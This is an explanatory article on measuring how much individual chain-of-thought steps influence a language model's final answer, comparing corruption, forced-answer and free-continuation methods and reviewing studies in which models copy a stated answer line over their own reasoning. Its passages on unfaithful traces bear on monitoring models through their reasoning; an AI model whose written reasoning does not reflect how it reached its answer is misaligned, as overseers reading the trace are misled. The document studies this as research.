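# Late steps in chain-of-thought reasoning: their causal weight and the meaning of late commitment

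## The question: does late influence show a late decision?

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text in which a language model works through a problem before giving its final answer. To find out what a trace contributes to the answer, researchers alter it or cut it short and see whether the answer changes. On some tasks, alterations near the end change the answer far more than alterations near the start. But the last line of a trace usually states the answer, and a model that merely repeated that line would produce the same pattern, whenever and however it had arrived at the answer. The pattern therefore isn't enough to show that the model settles on its answer late.

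### How a trace yields an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the question and everything it has already written. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model produces its answer in the same way, from the question and the reasoning trace together. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives this dependence of every token on all earlier ones as the reason long traces are hard to break down, and uses sentences as a manageable unit. Other studies divide traces into lines of calculation. Here, a step means either unit, and its relative position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end.

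In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a three-step trace to explain their experiments. The problem is to compute 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The first step expands 5! to 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, the second gives the product, 120, and the third states that the final answer is 120. The steps' relative positions in the trace are 0, 0.5 and 1.

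The expansion can influence the answer directly, because it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer, and indirectly, because it shapes the product, which shapes the answer line. If the expansion had stopped at 4, the product would probably have been 24, and the answer line would have matched it. The model could then have answered 24 without using the expansion again.

### Direct and total effect

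*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the distinction between these routes with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the difference it makes when patients take aspirin as they normally would, while its direct effect is the difference it makes when the experimenter keeps the aspirin dose fixed.

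The later steps in a trace correspond to the aspirin. An experimenter measures a step's total effect by changing it and letting the model rewrite everything after it, and its direct effect by changing it but keeping the later steps word for word. Suppose the experimenter changes the product in the example to 100. If the model rewrites the later steps, it will probably give 100 as its final answer, so the total effect is large. If the old answer line stays in place, the trace contradicts itself and the model may well answer 120, which would mean the step has no direct effect.

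The direct effect also depends on the level at which the intermediate variable is held. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, so the drug has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero but has one when aspirin is held at a higher level. Similarly, the product might seem to have no direct effect if the text after it is fixed as an answer line that reads 120, but a decisive one if that text is fixed as a closing sentence with no number in it.

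Most experiments on traces use one of three procedures:

- In a corruption test, the experimenter alters or deletes a step, keeps the rest of the trace and asks for the answer.
- For a forced answer, the experimenter cuts the trace off at some step and makes the model answer at once.
- In free continuation, the model reasons on from some step to its own ending, many times over, and the experimenter counts the answers.

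A corruption test freezes the steps after the corrupted one, so it measures only that step's direct effect. The answer line has no steps after it, so its direct and total effects are the same. The expansion may affect the answer almost entirely through the steps that follow it, in which case the test will miss most of its effect. The method is therefore somewhat biased towards late steps. Free continuation avoids this bias, but *Thought Branches* (2025) documents that reasoning models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so removing a step may not remove its content.

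### The experiments of 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its traces at all. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, compared with about 144 in those that Bogdan and colleagues examined two years later.

In one experiment, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence in turn and forced an answer. When they cut the 5! trace after the expansion, for example, the forced answer is 50. In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model then rewrote the rest of the trace before answering. In their example, the product becomes 100 and the answer line repeats it. This second experiment measures a total effect because the later steps could change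 in response to the mistake.

For each task, they plotted how often the answer matched the one from the full, unaltered trace against the share of the trace that came before the cut or mistake. They scored dependence as the area above this curve, so a score of 0 would mean that the intervention never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Dependence, trace cut | Dependence, mistake inserted |
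|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 fields) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
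| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the bottom three tasks and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Answers did not always depend more on the trace when it improved accuracy more. On LogiQA, the trace added about one point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. When models added 2 to 16 numbers, their answers with and without a trace agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies little on the trace when it can already predict the answer.

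Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the same dependence on difficulty with a newer version of the inserted-mistake test. They took traces that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut the trace there and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The GSM8K corruptions were numerical and the others verbal, so difficulty may not explain all of the gap between GSM8K and the other two. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard can be compared more fairly because the same five kinds of corruption were used on both, and each kind misled the model more often on BIG-Bench Hard, the harder set, by 12 to 24 percentage points. A step's position can affect the answer only on tasks where the trace itself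 does.

### From late influence to late decision

Lanham and colleagues drew a conclusion about timing from their forced answers. If further steps no longer change the answer, they reasoned, the model wrote those steps after the conclusion was already settled. The inference under examination here goes in the other direction, from the presence of influence to the absence of a settled answer:

1. Changing the late steps of a trace alters the answer most.
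2. A model decides its answer at the point where changes alter the answer most.
3. So the model decides its answer late.

"Decides" is shorthand for a point after which the answer no longer changes, by some stated test, and implies nothing about awareness.

Evidence supports the first premise. On AQuA, the forced answers seldom matched the final answer until the last two steps. Garcia (2026) provides clearer evidence in *The Last Word Often Wins*, which corrupted GSM8K traces one third at a time and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Accuracy was 0.97 with intact traces, 0.98 with the first third corrupted, 0.97 with the middle third corrupted, and 0.21 with the final third corrupted. Jia and Mu's figure of 3.9% comes from the same benchmark. The models differ and Garcia corrupted far more text, but the gap between the two results suggests that a step's measured weight depends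 heavily on what the model is allowed to do after the change.

Other work disputes the premise. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a depth beyond which further steps have negligible or even negative influence on the answer, and concludes that influence is concentrated in the early and middle steps. But that depth is roughly 70 to 100% of the way through the trace, and on GSM8K it falls at step 5 of 6, so many steps in the second half could still be influential.

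The second premise usually goes unstated, though Garcia comes close to stating it when describing corruption studies as inferring which steps are "computationally important" from the loss of accuracy. An altered step gives the model text that its own reasoning would not have produced, so the effect of the change doesn't show when the model had settled on its answer. In the 5! trace, a model that has written the expansion might already be certain to finish with 120 without interference, and still answer 100 when someone edits the answer line.

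Measurements that don't change the text of the trace can contradict the conclusion that the decision came late. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer at the end of each step and found that it often jumps to a stable high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Measuring a model's internal activations raises a different problem, because they can contain information without that information determining the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carries of an addition problem from a model's activations, but could not reliably change the answer by manipulating those activations.

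### Rival explanations

If late steps have the most influence on some task, one explanation is that the late step states the answer and the model copies it. Lanham and colleagues remark in a footnote that their model almost always states its answer in the final steps of the trace, which is also where the forced answers on AQuA come to match the final answer. Garcia extends this idea and hypothesizes that a model given a finished trace follows the explicit answer text, even where the intermediate steps support a different answer. Copying would explain the last line's influence but would not show when the model decided, because it could still have worked out the answer step by step while writing the trace.

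Another explanation is that the late step affects the answer but only carries out what an earlier step decided. In the 5! trace, once the expansion is written, the multiplication has only one correct result, though a mistake in it will still spoil the answer. Bogdan and colleagues describe a longer case, in which a model is asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 takes up. The model first works towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five symbols and overlooking that the leading 6 needs only three. At sentence 13 it starts converting the number into decimal, and by sentence 41 that calculation has produced the correct answer, 19. In free continuations, the chance of a correct answer rises steeply at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this change, because the model has not yet done the calculation. Across their traces, calculating sentences shifted forced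 answers the most, while planning and backtracking sentences had more influence on the answers that free continuations reached.

The late step may also be a guess. Lanham and colleagues noticed that when an inserted mistake led to a result missing from the answer choices, their model often picked the closest choice. In their example, the corrupted reasoning arrives at 6%, the choices include 4.67% and 7.2%, and the model picks 4.67%. They present this as a case of picking the closest, but 7.2% is slightly closer and is also the correct answer, so the calculation does not explain the choice. Such a guess still settles the answer late, which is consistent with the conclusion about timing. But it undermines the further assumption that a step which settles the answer also contains the reason for it.

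### Why the choice between them matters

Jia and Mu point out that monitoring a model through its trace makes sense only if the trace constrains the answer. Even then, a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer has to know which part of the trace to read. If the model decides late because of its last steps, the reasons are in those steps. If it copies an earlier result, the answer line is the least informative sentence in the trace. If it is completing a calculation, the reader needs to find the step that started it, such as sentence 13 in the binary-digit problem. If it guesses, the trace may contain no reasons for the answer, however orderly the text around the guess looks.

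These readings also affect how developers run and train models. Scalena and colleagues stopped models once the answer had stabilised, which shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. Stopping early would reduce accuracy wherever the last steps still decide the answer. Process reward models score individual steps during training, so they depend on correctly identifying which steps contributed to the answer. Garcia is concerned that they may reward a model more for stating the answer than for the reasoning that produced it.

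## How the effect of a single step is measured

An experimenter looking for the step that matters most in a trace first has to choose a measure, because the usual measures can each give a different answer. The following example and all its numbers are invented. A shop receives three boxes of 12 pens, eight pens are broken, and a model has to work out how many are usable. It writes four steps, s1 to s4.

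| Text so far | Forced-answer confidence in 28 | Success under free continuation | Confidence lost by corrupting this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10 | 0.60 | – |
| s1: count all pens, subtract the broken ones | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0 |
| s2: 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| s3: 36 − 8 = 28 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| s4: The answer is 28 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The answer line (s4) has the largest effect in the corruption test. With forced answers, the largest rise comes at the subtraction (s3), and with free continuation it comes at the plan (s1).

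### Corrupting a step and keeping the rest

Garcia defines accuracy as the share of problems on which the model gives the right answer after reading the question and a trace. The loss from corrupting the steps at some set of positions P is then:

loss(P) = accuracy with the intact trace − accuracy with the steps in P corrupted

P can be a single step or a longer stretch, such as the thirds that Garcia corrupted. Garcia swapped plus for minus and times for divided by, and added one to numbers, so that a sentence kept its form but became false. As in any corruption test, the loss is a direct effect.

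A loss near zero may mean either that the step does not matter or that the model can answer from the question alone, in which case corrupting any part of the trace would do little harm. Garcia therefore adds a control in which the model sees only the question. A position counts as load-bearing only if the model is reliably more accurate with the intact trace than with the question alone, and corrupting that position lowers accuracy on the same problems.

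For a single trace, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so the table uses the model's confidence in 28 instead. Corrupting s4, for example by writing "The answer is 29", lowers that confidence from 0.99 to 0.20. Deleting s4 would lower it by only 0.04, because the remaining text would end at s3, where the forced-answer confidence is already 0.95. The other 0.75 of the drop from corruption comes from the influence of the false statement and does not measure what the true one contributed.

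### Forcing an answer after each step

With forced answers, the experimenter compares the model's confidence just after a step with its confidence just before it:

gain(i) = confidence in the answer after steps 1 to i − confidence after steps 1 to i − 1

In the pens trace the gains are 0.05, 0.25, 0.55 and 0.04. They add up to 0.89, the final confidence minus the initial one, because each confidence in between is added once and subtracted once. A fixed total is therefore divided among the steps. A step that repeats an established result can account for almost none of it, and most of it comes from the step that makes the answer readable from the text.

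This is also a direct effect, but the later steps are absent rather than held fixed. In Pearl's example, this corresponds to holding the aspirin dose at zero.

Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers at each sentence and compared the whole distribution of answers before the sentence with the distribution after it. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that actually follow another:

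KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It detects a switch from one wrong answer to another, which measuring only the gain in confidence in the right answer would miss, but it doesn't show whether the step helped or hurt.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine forced answers with corruption. They shift the numbers in a step slightly, cut the trace right after it and record the model's confidence in the answer that it gives after the full trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well:

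- necessity = confidence with the step intact − confidence with it altered, given intact earlier steps
- sufficiency = the same difference, given altered earlier steps

Their True Thinking Score is the average of the absolute values of the two differences. The second test is meant for steps such as self-checks. If a model has already subtracted 8 from 36 correctly, altering a repeat of that subtraction may change nothing, so the repeat has low necessity. But if the first subtraction was wrong, a correct repeat may correct the answer, so it has high sufficiency. Zhao and colleagues found that the two values can differ for the same step, so a single corruption test will miss some steps the model can use.

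Most steps scored low on both. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's traces), the mean score on AIME, a mathematics competition, was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Later steps scored higher on average, but the forced answer probably accounts for some of this apparent late influence. After s1 in the pens trace, the model's confidence in 28 is only 0.15, so altering s1 can't lower it by more than 0.15, however much the plan matters to the rest of the solution.

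### Letting the model reason on

Free continuation removes that ceiling, because the model gets to finish its calculations before answering. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from there:

potential(i) = probability of a correct final answer, given the question and steps 1 to i

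Bachmann and colleagues estimate the potential by sampling 128 continuations and counting the correct ones. If the potential rises over a stretch of the trace, the model has got past something it often fails at, and if it falls, the stretch has led the model astray. A flat stretch means the model can reliably produce those steps by itself, but it may still need to write them, as in their example of a long multiplication. In the pens trace, s2 and s3 together raise the success rate by only 0.07, yet a model made to answer right after s1 would have just 0.15 confidence in 28.

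The choice of traces affects these curves too. The success rate before a step is the average of the success rates after each step the model might write next, weighted by how likely each one is, so the average gain from a step across all traces is zero. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces with a correct final answer, the average success rate never falls from one point to the next. Selecting those traces favours steps that happened to go well, so a study of correct traces will find that steps help on average, even if the model is no more likely to write a helpful step than a harmful one.

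The rise at s1, from 0.60 to 0.92, also understates the plan's effect, because many continuations from the bare question would begin with the same plan anyway. Suppose 50 out of 100 do, and 46 of those reach the answer, 28. Since 60 of the 100 succeed overall, only 14 of the 50 that begin differently succeed. The plan therefore raises the success rate from 0.28 to 0.92.

Bogdan and colleagues correct for this in their measure of counterfactual importance. They sample 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they keep only those that begin with a sentence of different meaning, which they identify by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences. The importance is the divergence between the two sets of answers:

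importance(i) = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after sentence i)

If every wrong answer in the pens problem is 36, the importance of s1 is 1.25 (using natural logarithms). Without the filter for meaning, it would be 0.39. Near the end of a trace, the divergence can become infinite, because an answer may occur without the sentence but never with it. All continuations after s4 give 28, so a single different answer among the alternatives would make the importance of the answer line infinite. Adding a small amount to each count avoids this.

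Both the potential and counterfactual importance capture total effects.

### Why the measures pick different steps

Corrupting the plan or either calculation barely changes the model's answer, because the model still reads "The answer is 28" at the end. Corruption therefore gives the most weight to the last text the model reads, provided that text states an answer. Forced answers give the most weight to the subtraction, where 28 first appears. Free continuation gives the most weight to the plan, because the main risk is that the model never thinks to subtract the broken pens, and once it has the plan it will probably do both calculations correctly.

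The gains in free-continuation success, like those from forced answers, have a fixed total (here 0.40, the difference between 0.60 and 1.00), but corruption losses do not. The losses sum to 0.84 in the pens trace. A trace with two answer lines might lose little when either is corrupted, while a trace that needs three numbers, each stated once, might lose nearly everything when any one is corrupted. It is therefore misleading to say that a last step with a loss of 0.79 contributed 79% of the result.

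### Effects of steps on other steps

A step can also matter by shaping the steps after it. To measure this influence, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, so that later tokens could not draw on it directly, and recorded how the predictions for each later sentence changed. These direct effects agreed only loosely with the total effects from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20), though noise in the resampling probably lowered the correlation.

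Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a cheaper method called AttriCoT. They divide the question, the trace and the written-out final answer into units, which in the trace are usually paragraphs. The procedure has three stages:

1. Remove one unit and leave the rest of the text as it was.
2. Run the model over the shortened text and record the log probability that it assigns to the original wording of every later unit, averaged over the unit's tokens.
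3. After doing this for every unit, fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model for a later unit t is:

log probability of t = constant + sum over earlier units j of β(j, t) × present(j) + error

Here present(j) is 1 if unit j is in the text and 0 otherwise, and β(j, t) is the importance of unit j for unit t. The model generates no new text, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units.

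When the experimenter removes only one unit at a time, the fitted β(j, t) is the log probability of t in the full text minus its log probability with j missing. The linear model does more than this subtraction only when several units are missing at once, as in an extended version of the method that also removes random pairs.

In the pens trace, deleting s2 would probably make the 36 in s3 more surprising, so β(2, 3) would be high. But it might not change the final answer, since s3 and s4 would still be there. AttriCoT measures direct effects on the wording of each later unit, so a high score doesn't imply a large effect on the answer.

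To test the method, Wei and colleagues had it rank the units before a target by importance. They then removed the highest-ranked ones, up to a fifth of all the earlier units, and plotted how far the target's log probability fell. A larger area under this curve means that the target depended more on the units ranked highest. They ran the test on five benchmarks, using four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters.

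On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was 3 to 19% larger than that of the sentence-removal method from *Thought Anchors*, which compares predictions over all possible tokens. It was 41 to 131% larger than the best result from prompting a language model to rank the units. AttriCoT's area was also larger on the other benchmarks, except with Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, where the *Thought Anchors* method had a larger area by less than the margin of error. Removing pairs of units as well doubled the computation and enlarged the area on GSM8K by less than 1%.

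The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it scores rankings by the fall in log probability after a removal, the same measure AttriCoT uses to produce them. AttriCoT's large lead over prompting is harder to explain this way. It suggests that a language model reading a trace is poor at identifying which passages the later text depended on.

Wei and colleagues also found that a step mostly affects what comes right after it. Its importance dropped quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off into a long tail. The rate of decline was similar in all four models, although it was noticeably slower for Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic.

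This decay can make late steps look more influential than they are. When Wei and colleagues averaged each step's effect over all later units, many of the curves rose steeply towards the end of the trace, which they consider an artifact. In a hypothetical text of 100 units, suppose each unit affects only the next one, always by 1. The first unit has 99 successors, so its average influence is about 0.01. The 99th has one successor, so its average influence is 1.

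They corrected for this by giving nearby units more weight in the average. The steep rise disappeared, and influence was roughly constant through the middle of the trace. At the end of the trace, it fell for both 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. For the two older models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell on the mathematics benchmarks and rose on the other three.

### Keeping only some of the steps

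Removing one step at a time can't show that a step matters if the step has a backup. If the pens trace contained the subtraction twice, deleting either copy would change little, and both would seem unimportant even if the model needed one of them. An experimenter can find such cases only by removing several steps together.

Zhao and colleagues checked their score by ranking the steps in traces from Nemotron3-Super-120B, a large open model, and giving the model shortened versions. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy.

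Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, searched for the smallest set of steps that still leads to the right answer. They studied five open models on two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and MATH-500, and used only problems that a model solved with its trace and usually failed without it. A subset of steps had to pass two tests. The first was sufficiency:

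sufficiency = share of five forced answers that are correct when the model sees only the subset

The sentence "The answer is 28" would pass this test alone. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also required that the model could plausibly have written the subset in response to the question. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the more surprising a model finds a text:

attainability = 1 − (perplexity of subset − perplexity of full trace) / (perplexity of bare answer − perplexity of full trace)

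The full trace scores 1, and the correct answer given immediately after the question scores 0. Sufficiency and attainability both had to be at least 0.8.

Before searching, they deleted every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it. They then found the shortest opening stretch of the trace that passed both tests, which was between 34 and 64% of the steps on average. They removed steps from that stretch one by one, starting with those that had the least influence on later steps according to the model's gradients, and put a step back if removing it brought either score below 0.8.

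The steps that remained made up 18 to 31% of the opening stretch, depending on the model and benchmark. Removing steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22 to 33%, and in one of the ten comparisons it left fewer steps than the gradient method. Most steps are evidently dispensable, but it is less clear that the remaining ones are special, because a trace may contain several small subsets that would each be enough, with the order of removal determining which one is left.

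Nikankin and colleagues also intervened on single steps while leaving the rest of the trace intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on sufficiency. They attribute this to redundancy in the traces. A step can therefore be indispensable in a shortened trace but make no difference in the full one, because its importance depends on which other steps are available.

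The preliminary deletions also left many traces no longer sufficient. Of the traces that had led to correct answers, only 33 to 71% still did so reliably without the answer-giving steps, and the share was about a third for all three DeepSeek models on HARP. These models may have relied on reading a stated answer, but the deletions could also remove real calculations. In the pens trace, the deletions would probably remove s3 along with s4, because a model can easily guess the answer from "36 − 8 = 28" alone.

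Among the traces that were not excluded, a step's position was a poor guide to its importance. Nikankin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the indispensable steps from the model's activations. It was roughly 80% accurate, and its predictions correlated only weakly with relative position. However, the exclusions had removed the steps most likely to show a strong effect at the end of a trace.

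## Late calculation or a stated answer: what corruption tests pick up

Nikankin and colleagues deleted every sentence that revealed the answer before looking for the steps that mattered. Garcia instead ran the same corruption test on traces with and without their answer line, to measure how much of the effect of corrupting the end of a trace comes from that line.

The traces came from GSM8K and ended with "The answer is" and a number. In most experiments, Garcia supplied the trace and the model only read it. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy had collapsed only when Garcia corrupted the final third. The model needed the trace, because it solved only 6 of 100 problems from the question alone. In a run of 1,000 problems with Qwen 2.5-7B, corrupting the final third reduced accuracy from 0.61 to 0.01.

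### Removing the answer line

Garcia then replaced the answer line with a filler sentence that contained no number, such as "The calculation above gives the result", and left the calculations unchanged. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the loss from corrupting the final third fell from 0.760 to 0.040. The table gives accuracy for the models tested in both formats. Garcia used MATH problems for the DeepSeek model, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and GSM8K problems for the others.

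| Model | Answer line | Intact trace | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Final third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | kept | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| | replaced | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3-mini | kept | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| | replaced | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | kept | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| | replaced | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
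| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | kept | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| | replaced | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | kept | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| | replaced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Without the line, corrupting the middle third causes the largest loss for Qwen 2.5-3B, 0.063, compared with 0.040 for the final third and 0.017 for the first. The uncertainty ranges for the middle and final thirds overlap, so the safer conclusion is that no third dominates. The shift is clearer on MATH, where corrupting the middle third reduced accuracy from 0.54 to 0.39 and corrupting either of the other thirds changed it by at most 0.03.

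The last calculations may still matter despite the small loss at the end. GSM8K solutions are short, and in a trace of three or four steps the final third may contain little besides the answer line. Once a filler replaces that line, little is left to corrupt. Garcia's explanation of an odd result for Qwen 2.5-7B is consistent with this. Without the answer line, corrupting the final third raised the model's accuracy from 0.27 to 0.39, which Garcia attributes to the corruption breaking up a filler that had been suppressing correct answers.

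The filler "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." also led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers and Qwen 2.5-7B to do so for 94 of 100. Garcia's more neutral filler largely fixed this in Phi-3-mini, but Qwen 2.5-7B, given intact reasoning, still solved fewer than half as many problems with that filler as with the answer line. Garcia therefore also looked at the 76 of 300 problems that Qwen 2.5-7B solved in both formats. On those, corrupting the final third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.974 with the answer line and by 0.105 without it. This comparison avoids the drop in the baseline, but it includes only problems the model could solve without the line.

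Replacing a correct answer line with a filler raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 0.34 to 0.90. A correct line should not make a problem harder, so the low score probably reflects how the model formatted its answers or how Garcia's program read them. The main result for Qwen 2.5-3B, a drop from 0.760 to 0.040, is also uncertain. The larger loss was measured on 100 problems and the smaller one on 300, and two of Garcia's tables list different fillers for the 300. On another set of GSM8K problems, the same model reached 0.58 without an answer line, compared with 0.96 in the table.

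Qwen3-8B doesn't fit the pattern. Corrupting the final third caused no loss with the answer line in place and a loss of 0.027 without it. Removing the line therefore made the end of the trace slightly more important, though Garcia counts the small loss as further support. The model ran in its thinking mode, where it can reason again before answering, and this may have let it repair the damage.

Garcia also presents the comparison as a re-analysis of the protocol that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. The comparison matches that protocol only loosely, because in Lanham and colleagues' test of inserted mistakes the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so it had no correct answer line from the old trace to copy. The confound therefore applies to corruption tests that keep the later text, but not to the 2023 results.

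### Traces that never state the answer

If the answer line causes the effect, traces without one should show a different pattern. Garcia built Hard-v3, a set of 60 synthetic problems whose traces start by assigning values from the question to named variables and end without restating the answer. Phi-3-mini solved 80% of them with intact traces. Corrupting the first third of the trace reduced this to 3%, while corrupting the middle third left it at 72% and corrupting the final third left it at 70%, both within the margin of error.

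With the first third of the trace corrupted, Phi-3-mini solved far fewer problems than the 23% it solved from the question alone, so the false values misled the model as well as depriving it of correct ones. Garcia designed the traces so that everything later depends on those early values. The results therefore show that early steps can matter most in a corruption test, but not how often natural traces have this structure. Qwen 2.5-3B also lost most from corruption of the first third, but it solved only 18% of the problems with the trace and 8% without it, too small a gap to establish that it used the trace at all.

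Garcia then added answer lines to these traces. A correct line raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.57 while the reasoning above it stayed the same. A wrong line reduced accuracy to zero, and the model gave that answer 62% of the time.

### A wrong answer after correct reasoning

When a third of a trace contains both calculations and the answer line, corrupting that third changes both. To separate their effects, Garcia combined correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line, using 300 problems per combination for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

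| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A correct answer line almost entirely made up for corrupted reasoning. Garcia concludes that the line matters far more than the reasoning, and on average it does. In the smaller model (3B), changing the line lowers accuracy by 0.60 when the reasoning is correct and by 0.93 when it is corrupted. Corrupting the reasoning lowers accuracy by 0.05 when the line is correct and by 0.38 when it is wrong. But a model that only copied the line would score near zero whenever the line was wrong. Given correct reasoning and a wrong line, the 3B model still answered 38 in 100 questions correctly, so it did use the calculations. A corruption test that leaves a correct answer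 line in place can't detect this use.

Garcia repeated the test on more models, again pairing correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. The last column of the table shows the share of problems on which the model gave that wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
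| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

These rows are not all comparable, because Garcia used two versions of the test and one ended with a more forceful wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 100% of the time in the forceful version and 59% of the time in the other. The 100% includes answers that differ from the wrong line only by a minus sign, such as −520 when the line states 520. Without those answers, the figure falls to 30%. Accuracy is zero either way, so the wrong line did stop the model from giving the correct answer.

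With the milder version throughout, the share of answers that followed the wrong line fell from 59% for the 7B Qwen 2.5 model to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. The 32B model could answer 30% of the problems without any trace, but this doesn't explain its resistance, because it followed the wrong line on only one of the 70 problems it couldn't answer that way. It solved every problem when a filler replaced the answer line, and corrupting any third of the trace lowered its accuracy by at most 0.02. The effect nearly vanishes at 32 billion parameters, so it is weak grounds for any claim about the much larger models that companies now deploy, none of which Garcia tested.

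Size isn't the only factor, though. In the forceful version, Qwen 2.5-14B followed the wrong line 17.5% of the time and the newer Qwen3-14B 48%. Training on reasoning traces didn't stop the distilled DeepSeek model from following it either. The behavior doesn't originate in instruction training (the later stage in which a model learns to follow requests), since Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time in the milder test without that training and 59% with it.

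*Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that altered end results can lead reasoning models to ignore correct steps. Garcia's controls show that the position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it into a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time. In another run, with 500 problems, a wrong answer misled the model in 5% of cases at the start of the trace, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. A sentence without an answer in the final position never produced the wrong answer in 100 trials. The model therefore responds to a stated answer close to the point where it has to give its own, not to position alone.

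The effect also occurs when the answers are words rather than numbers. On 150 commonsense problems with answers such as "grateful", Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 76% of the time. Corrupting the sentence that stated the answer reduced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.29, while corrupting the preceding sentence made no difference.

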